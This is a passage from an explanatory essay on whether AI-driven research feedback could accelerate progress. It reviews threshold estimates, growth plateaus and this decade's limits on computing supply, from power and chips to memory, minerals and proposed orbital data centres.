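Higher output adds another feedback loop because it pays for more research. In a simulation that Davidson and colleagues calibrated to recent trends, fully automating software research and automating 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. That seems to require strikingly little automation in the rest of the economy.

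Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not overturn the result if AI takes over tasks quickly enough. This answers the worry that a few jobs only humans can do would hold everything else back, but it is less convincing about energy or factory equipment. Automating electricians' work can help build power stations faster, but it does not itself generate electricity, and the stations still take time to build.

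### Whether the feedback is strong enough yet

Models like these need numbers for how strongly each step affects the next, and most of those numbers don't exist. Cunningham and colleagues reduce the problem to three factors. For progress to sustain itself without any growth in human labour or compute, they require

$$\frac{g_A}{g_R} \times \varepsilon_{R} \times \varepsilon_{C} > 1$$

The first factor is the ratio of the growth of algorithmic efficiency, $g_A$, to the growth of research effort, $g_R$. Both have grown roughly threefold a year, so the ratio is about 1. The last factor, $\varepsilon_C$, measures how much algorithmic progress improves AI. It is about 6.5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many AI tests, so a tenfold gain in efficiency adds about 15 points. The middle factor, $\varepsilon_R$, measures how much one extra point adds to research effort, and it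 has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15.

Each new point would have to make AI research nearly 17% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would pass the threshold if switching to the newer model made its research that much more productive.

To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume AI gave engineers no clear benefit at the start and take a fourfold gain from a later survey at Anthropic, which works out to about 9% per point, compounded. The fourfold gain is probably too high, because it came from engineers' own reports about another model, Claude Mythos Preview. Faster engineering also speeds up research less than proportionally, because experiments need compute too. They conclude that progress is not yet accelerating by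 itself, though the feedback seems to be getting stronger.

The conclusion depends heavily on the estimate of past algorithmic progress. The paper lists several estimates, including 3.5-fold and tenfold a year for the whole process of developing a model. The next table shows the product of the three factors for different estimates, assuming research effort grows threefold a year. The twofold gain is the top of the range that technical workers reported in a METR survey.

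| Algorithmic progress per year | If AI doubled productivity | If AI quadrupled it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| 3.5 times | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| 10 times | 0.59 | 1.18 |

Only the last combination passes the threshold, and it uses the highest estimate of progress and a productivity gain that is probably exaggerated. Research effort may also now be more than tripling each year. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had risen a hundredfold in six months. If each unit of effort now produces less progress than before, the product is lower. The feedback is probably still too weak, but a few better measurements could change that conclusion.

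Experiments on AI agents also suggest that returns diminish quickly. METR's researchers had agents speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found easy improvements at first, but their results levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, much sooner than those of human contributors. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare such an agent to an apple-picking robot that is useful for the low branches. The agents' results come from a single run, and a better agent might improve further.

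In a separate note for METR (2026), two of the paper's economists wrote that bottlenecks in data, compute or experiments could make an acceleration fizzle out. They did not find overwhelming evidence for any of these bottlenecks, and could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

### Plateaus that follow from the equations

Most of these models contain no explanation of where growth ends. The table distinguishes between endings that result from how the inputs work together and endings that modelers chose in advance.

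| Model | What happens in the end | Where the ending comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Research equation, AI labour, λ above β | Infinity at a finite date | No limit in the equation |
| Fixed compute, elasticity below 1 | Progress slows but does not stop | Shortage of experiments |
| *GATE* | Software, hardware and usable compute approach ceilings | Values that users or researchers choose |
| Davidson and colleagues' simulation | Singularity within six years | No limit strong enough to prevent it |
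| Cunningham and colleagues' example below | Capability levels off | Fixed training compute |

*GATE* also covers a limited period. Its researchers usually report 80 years of results but calculate 160, so that the planner doesn't behave as if the world were about to end in year 80. If the economy is still growing when the results end, that isn't evidence that it would grow forever. Separately, as is common in models of this type, the growth rate levels off after full automation, and output keeps rising at that steady rate.

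The clearest plateau comes from an extreme case in which better algorithms only help if there is enough compute to use them. Cunningham and colleagues write capability as

$$\text{capability} = \min(A, T) \times T$$

where *A* is algorithmic efficiency and *T* is training compute, in suitable units. If *T* stays at 100, raising *A* from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising *A* further, to 1,000 or a million, adds nothing until someone builds more computers. AI researchers could keep discovering better algorithms at an accelerating pace, with no visible effect on what AI can do.

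Limits within the software can cause a similar plateau. Suppose training has two necessary parts that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduces that part's compute to zero, the total falls only by half. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt", because progress stalls until AI also learns to improve the other part. Some parts also have natural limits. For example, a program that already uses a chip at 50% of its maximum speed can become at most twice as fast.

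In the extreme case, these plateaus would occur if the supply of training compute stopped growing, even without a shortage of atoms or a limit on intelligence. Doubling that supply would quadruple the level of the plateau. How quickly companies can expand the supply therefore matters more than any distant physical limit, at least if algorithms continue to depend on large training runs.

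## Supply limits on computing this decade

In 2024, Epoch AI estimated how far the supply of computing could grow before 2030. Compute for the largest training runs had been growing about fourfold a year, and Epoch AI concluded that this could probably continue until a run used 2 × 10^29 FLOP, about 10,000 times as much as GPT-4. More than two years later, parts of the forecast can be checked, including its prediction of which shortage would come first.

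### Four limits in the 2024 forecast

Epoch AI's researchers estimated the largest training run that electric power, chip production, training data and signal delay would each allow. They counted chips in H100-equivalents, each with the computing power of one Nvidia H100, and data in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

| Limit | Supply available by 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
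| Power at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power from sites across the United States | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Signal delay | at least 290 to 440 microseconds per layer | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

The power estimate starts from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100 chips. Each chip needed 1,700 watts, including cooling and networking, so the whole run needed 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would take 5,000 times as much computation. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, lower-precision arithmetic to double that efficiency, and training to last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the larger run would need about 200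 times as much power as the Llama run, or roughly 6 gigawatts.

Epoch AI expected power to run short first and chips second. It forecast that the capacity of American data centres would grow from 40 to 90 gigawatts by 2030, with 60 going to other uses and 30 to AI. The best-supplied company might put 26% of AI's share, about 8 gigawatts, into a single training run. Epoch AI's median forecast was that 100 million H100-equivalents would be available for one run, about five times as many as the run would need.

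The data range is so wide because of how training scales. A model needs about 6 operations per parameter (adjustable number) for each token, and the training rule mentioned earlier calls for 20 tokens per parameter. With *D* tokens, the training run is then

$$C = 6 \times \frac{D}{20} \times D = 0.3\,D^2$$

Since *D* is squared, a 50-fold uncertainty about the supply of data becomes a 2,500-fold uncertainty about the training run.

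Signal delay matters because developers train a model on one batch of data at a time, and each batch has to pass through all the layers in order. Nine months is about 24 million seconds, enough for 240 million batches if each takes a tenth of a second. At 60 million tokens per batch, that is 1.4 × 10^16 tokens, for which the formula gives 6 × 10^31 FLOP. Buying more chips would not raise this figure, but connecting them differently or using larger batches could.

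### Training runs since the forecast

The largest training runs in 2024 used around 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Fourfold annual growth would bring that to 2 × 10^26 in 2025 and 8 × 10^26 in 2026. Training is on this trend or slightly ahead of it. Epoch AI puts xAI's Grok 4, from 2025, at about 5 × 10^26, and the rough estimate for GPT-6 Astra in the section on Forethought was 1.6 × 10^27, twice the trend. Growing fourfold a year from Astra's level, training runs would reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP three and a half years later, around the beginning of 2030.

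Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?*, a 2025 update that Google DeepMind commissioned, gives a similar figure of about 10^29 FLOP but describes power and data as less serious constraints. According to the update, power is unlikely to be a bottleneck before 2028, because developers can build solar panels with batteries or gas generators off the grid and spread a training run over several sites. Human-written text should last until at least 2027, and reasoning models have since given better evidence that developers can train on AI-generated text.

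According to the full report, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, training compute grows four- to fivefold a year, but the world's installed AI computing power grows only about 2.3-fold. Both rates can continue for now because a single large training run uses only about 2.5% of the installed chips. If training compute grows fourfold a year, that share rises by 74% a year and passes 26% after a little over four years, in late 2029. After that, the largest runs could grow only about as fast as the world's stock of chips, unless they lasted longer or one company got an even larger share.

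### Memory and packaging

So far, chips have been scarcer than power. An AI chip has three main parts that are hard to make: a logic die that does the arithmetic, stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that supply it with data, and advanced packaging that joins them. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC calls its packaging process CoWoS. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used more than 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM supply in 2025, but only about 12% of the most advanced logic dies.

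Memory was perhaps the tightest of the three by late 2025, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). It quotes an executive at the memory maker Micron calling this the biggest mismatch between supply and demand in his 25 years in the industry. *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, states that chip production began to limit the growth of AI computing in 2026 because new manufacturing capacity takes years to build.

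Epoch AI expected the reverse order. Its forecast could still be right, because it concerned the largest training run possible in 2030, and power could become the tighter limit by then. Epoch AI also correctly identified packaging and memory as the weak points in chip production.

Supply in this industry can grow very fast even during a shortage. According to Epoch AI, CoWoS capacity was 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. That is more than fourfold growth in two years, while the 2024 forecast assumed that chip production would grow by 30% to 100% a year, or at most fourfold in two years. The number of chips grew more slowly than the number of wafers because newer chips take up more room on each wafer. The HBM market grew from $18 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in 2025, although higher prices may explain some of that.

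AI companies use only a small share of the world's advanced logic dies. If supplies of packaging and memory grew enough, they could in principle buy about eight times as many dies before using up the world's supply. Phone and computer makers would lose out, as they already do with memory. In 2025, demand for AI chips raised memory prices for phones, cars and game consoles.

Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may reflect a gap between chip generations. Some suppliers are growing much faster than the average. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that shipments of Google's TPU chips through Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to two million H100-equivalents.

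By January 2026, the world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). A training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP needs a world stock of about 100 million, if one company can get a fifth of it. The stock would reach that size by the end of 2030 if it grew 46% a year, or by spring 2028 if it grew 2.3-fold a year. The current bottleneck is therefore mild by the standard of the 2024 forecast, but it feels severe to AI companies because demand for computing is growing even faster than supply.

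### Power, grids and money

The largest AI data centre in Epoch AI's records, built by Amazon for Anthropic at New Carlisle in Indiana, cost about $35 billion. It has the computing power of about 700,000 H100 chips and a power capacity of 1.1 gigawatts. In a paper with the American research institute EPRI, Epoch AI expects the largest training runs in 2030 to draw 4 to 16 gigawatts, about as much as 4 to 15 such sites. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the power needs of leading AI supercomputers have doubled every year. At that pace, they would grow from 1.1 to 6 gigawatts in about two and a half years.

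Connecting a power station to the grid can take longer than building it. In the United States, developers can build gas and solar plants in under two years, and the country added 25 gigawatts of gas capacity a year between 2000 and 2010. But transformers can take up to two years to arrive, new generators wait an average of five years for a grid connection, and a transmission line takes about ten years, according to Epoch AI. The International Energy Agency warned in April 2025 that grid delays could hold up about a fifth of planned data-centre projects. These delays explain the interest in putting gas turbines and solar panels beside the data centre, which costs more but avoids the wait for a grid connection.

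AI companies can probably afford that price. Epoch AI estimated that by 2030 the power infrastructure for a training run would cost about 40% as much as the chips. It thought construction beyond roughly 100 gigawatts would need an unprecedented effort, and it did not estimate how much power such an effort could supply.

The chips themselves are harder to pay for. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* estimates that hardware costs grow 1.9-fold a year, and *AI in 2030* expects a leading training cluster to cost about $200 billion by the end of the decade. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Past that point, they have to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings to keep expanding. They can do this for years if investors expect large returns,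 but if investors lost confidence, computing would grow more slowly even with plenty of chips and power.

There is also a delay between spending and the computing it provides. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, the semiconductor analyst Dylan Patel said that only part of the large cloud companies' roughly $600 billion in capital spending pays for computers that start running in the same year, while much of the rest goes toward preparing for later years. A slowdown in spending would therefore take time to affect the amount of computing available.

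### Silicon, gallium and copper

None of these shortages comes from a lack of atoms. Epoch AI estimates that the world made 3.2 to 3.5 million advanced wafers for the chips of 2025. A standard wafer is 30 centimetres across and contains about 128 grams of silicon, so together they contained around 430 tonnes. The world produces several million tonnes of silicon metal a year, and silicon makes up more than a quarter of the Earth's crust. The equipment and skill needed to purify silicon and print circuits on it are scarce.

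Pure quartz is a more plausible limit. Manufacturers melt silicon in quartz crucibles, and much of the quartz pure enough for this comes from mines around one town, Spruce Pine in North Carolina. When Hurricane Helene closed those mines in September 2024, chipmakers worried about their supply. Quartz is one of the most common minerals on Earth, but few deposits are this pure, and purifying ordinary quartz to the same standard is expensive.

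Gallium, which is used in power electronics and some of the lasers that connect chips, can run short even when there is plenty in the ground. The US Geological Survey estimates that the world produced about 760 tonnes of raw gallium in 2024, 99% of it in China. The world's bauxite, the ore of aluminium, contains more than a million tonnes of gallium, of which less than a tenth may be recoverable. Even 100,000 tonnes would last about 130 years at the 2024 rate. But only refineries with the right equipment can extract it, and most of them are in China. China banned gallium exports to the United States in December 2024 and suspended the ban in November 2025.

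Copper is the most plausible mining limit, because data centres and power grids both need a lot of it. At a rough industry figure of 30 tonnes per megawatt, 100 gigawatts of data centres would take about three million tonnes. The US Geological Survey puts world mine production at 23 million tonnes a year and reserves at 980 million. Reserves include only the copper that miners could extract profitably now, so they tend to grow when prices rise. That much demand could push up prices for several years, since new mines need permits and are slow to open, but it would use only about 0.3% of reserves.

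### Data centres in orbit

Delays on the ground have encouraged companies to consider space, where solar panels in a suitable orbit receive almost constant sunlight and need no grid connection. Google announced Project Suncatcher in November 2025. Its example design is a cluster of 81 satellites that carry TPU chips and exchange data by laser, orbiting within a one-kilometre radius about 650 kilometres above the Earth. Google says a solar panel there could produce up to eight times as much energy as one on the ground. It plans to launch two prototypes with the satellite company Planet by early 2027. It calculates that launch prices would have to fall to about $200 a kilogram for costs to be comparable to those of data centres on Earth, and considers this possible by the mid-2030s.

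In January 2026 SpaceX asked the US Federal Communications Commission for permission to operate up to a million data-centre satellites. When SpaceX took over xAI the following month, Elon Musk said that launching a million tonnes of satellites a year, with 100 kilowatts of computing per tonne, would add 100 gigawatts of capacity annually. He also estimated that space would be the cheapest place for AI computing within two to three years.

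Launching a million tonnes a year would take 5,000 flights of a rocket that carries 200 tonnes, or nearly 14 a day. The world made roughly 300 orbital launches in 2025.

Heat is a more basic problem. There is no air or water in orbit to carry it away, so satellites can only radiate it, as Sandberg's planet-sized computers would have to. A flat radiator that emits 90% as well as an ideal surface gives off, from its two sides together,

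$$2 \times 0.9 \times \sigma T^4 \approx 830\ \text{watts per square metre}$$

at 300 kelvin. One gigawatt of computing then needs 1.2 square kilometres of radiator, and slightly more in practice because the radiator also absorbs some heat from the Sun and the Earth. The solar panels need about twice that area, 2.4 square kilometres, if they turn 30% of the sunlight into electricity. Neither figure breaks any physical law, and running the radiators at 350 kelvin would nearly halve their size.

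The difficulty is weight. At Musk's figure of 100 kilowatts per tonne, a gigawatt of capacity weighs 10,000 tonnes. If the chips account for 1,000 of those, the panels, radiators, frames, shielding and engines together can weigh only 2.5 kilograms per square metre of panel and radiator, the same as window glass one millimetre thick.

Launching 10,000 tonnes of satellites per gigawatt at $200 a kilogram would cost $2 billion per gigawatt, far less than the roughly $32 billion per gigawatt spent at New Carlisle. At recent prices for large rockets, $1,500 to $3,000 a kilogram, it would cost $15 to $30 billion, and heavier satellites would cost proportionally more. Using a public calculator he built, the aerospace engineer Andrew McCalip has estimated that orbital data centres would cost roughly three times as much as those on the ground. His result depends heavily on launch price and satellite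 weight, the two numbers on which SpaceX is most optimistic.

Chips in orbit must also survive radiation, and technicians can't easily replace the ones that fail. Google tested its chips in a proton beam and found that the memory was the most sensitive part. Problems appeared only at nearly three times the dose Google expects over five years. Google lists cooling, communication with the ground and reliability among the remaining engineering problems. The hardware in orbit has been tiny compared with the plans. Starcloud, a start-up, launched a satellite with a single H100 in November 2025, while 100 gigawatts would power roughly a hundred million such chips.

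Even a successful orbital data centre would need the same packaging and memory as one on Earth, and those are the parts in shortest supply. Moving to space would help mainly if power or permits became the tighter limit. It would matter more over a much longer period, because it is also the first step towards capturing more of the Sun's output.

### A slowdown mistaken for a ceiling

Supply bottlenecks affect how fast AI can improve this decade. If the largest training runs can grow only as fast as the stock of chips after about 2029, their growth would slow from fourfold to 2.3-fold a year, and a thousandfold increase would take 8.3 years instead of 5. In takeoff models where chip prices rise when demand surges, a delay like this also weakens the feedback from AI research.

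Such a slowdown does not imply a ceiling. Sales of new computing capacity grew sixfold in 2023 and then 2.5-fold a year, about half the earlier rate on a logarithmic scale. On a logistic curve, growth falls to half its original rate when the quantity reaches half its ceiling. A logistic curve fitted in 2024 would therefore have implied that sales could at most double from there, but they have since risen about tenfold.

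The limits in this section depend on how many factories, power lines and mines people have built, and people can build more. The physical limits are much further away. AI data centres draw tens of gigawatts, while the Earth receives about 170 million gigawatts of sunlight. Growth of 2.3-fold a year would close most of that gap in under 20 years, but the memory shortage of 2025 is not evidence of whether growth can continue for that long, because it would have looked much the same if the Earth received ten times as much sunlight or a tenth as much.
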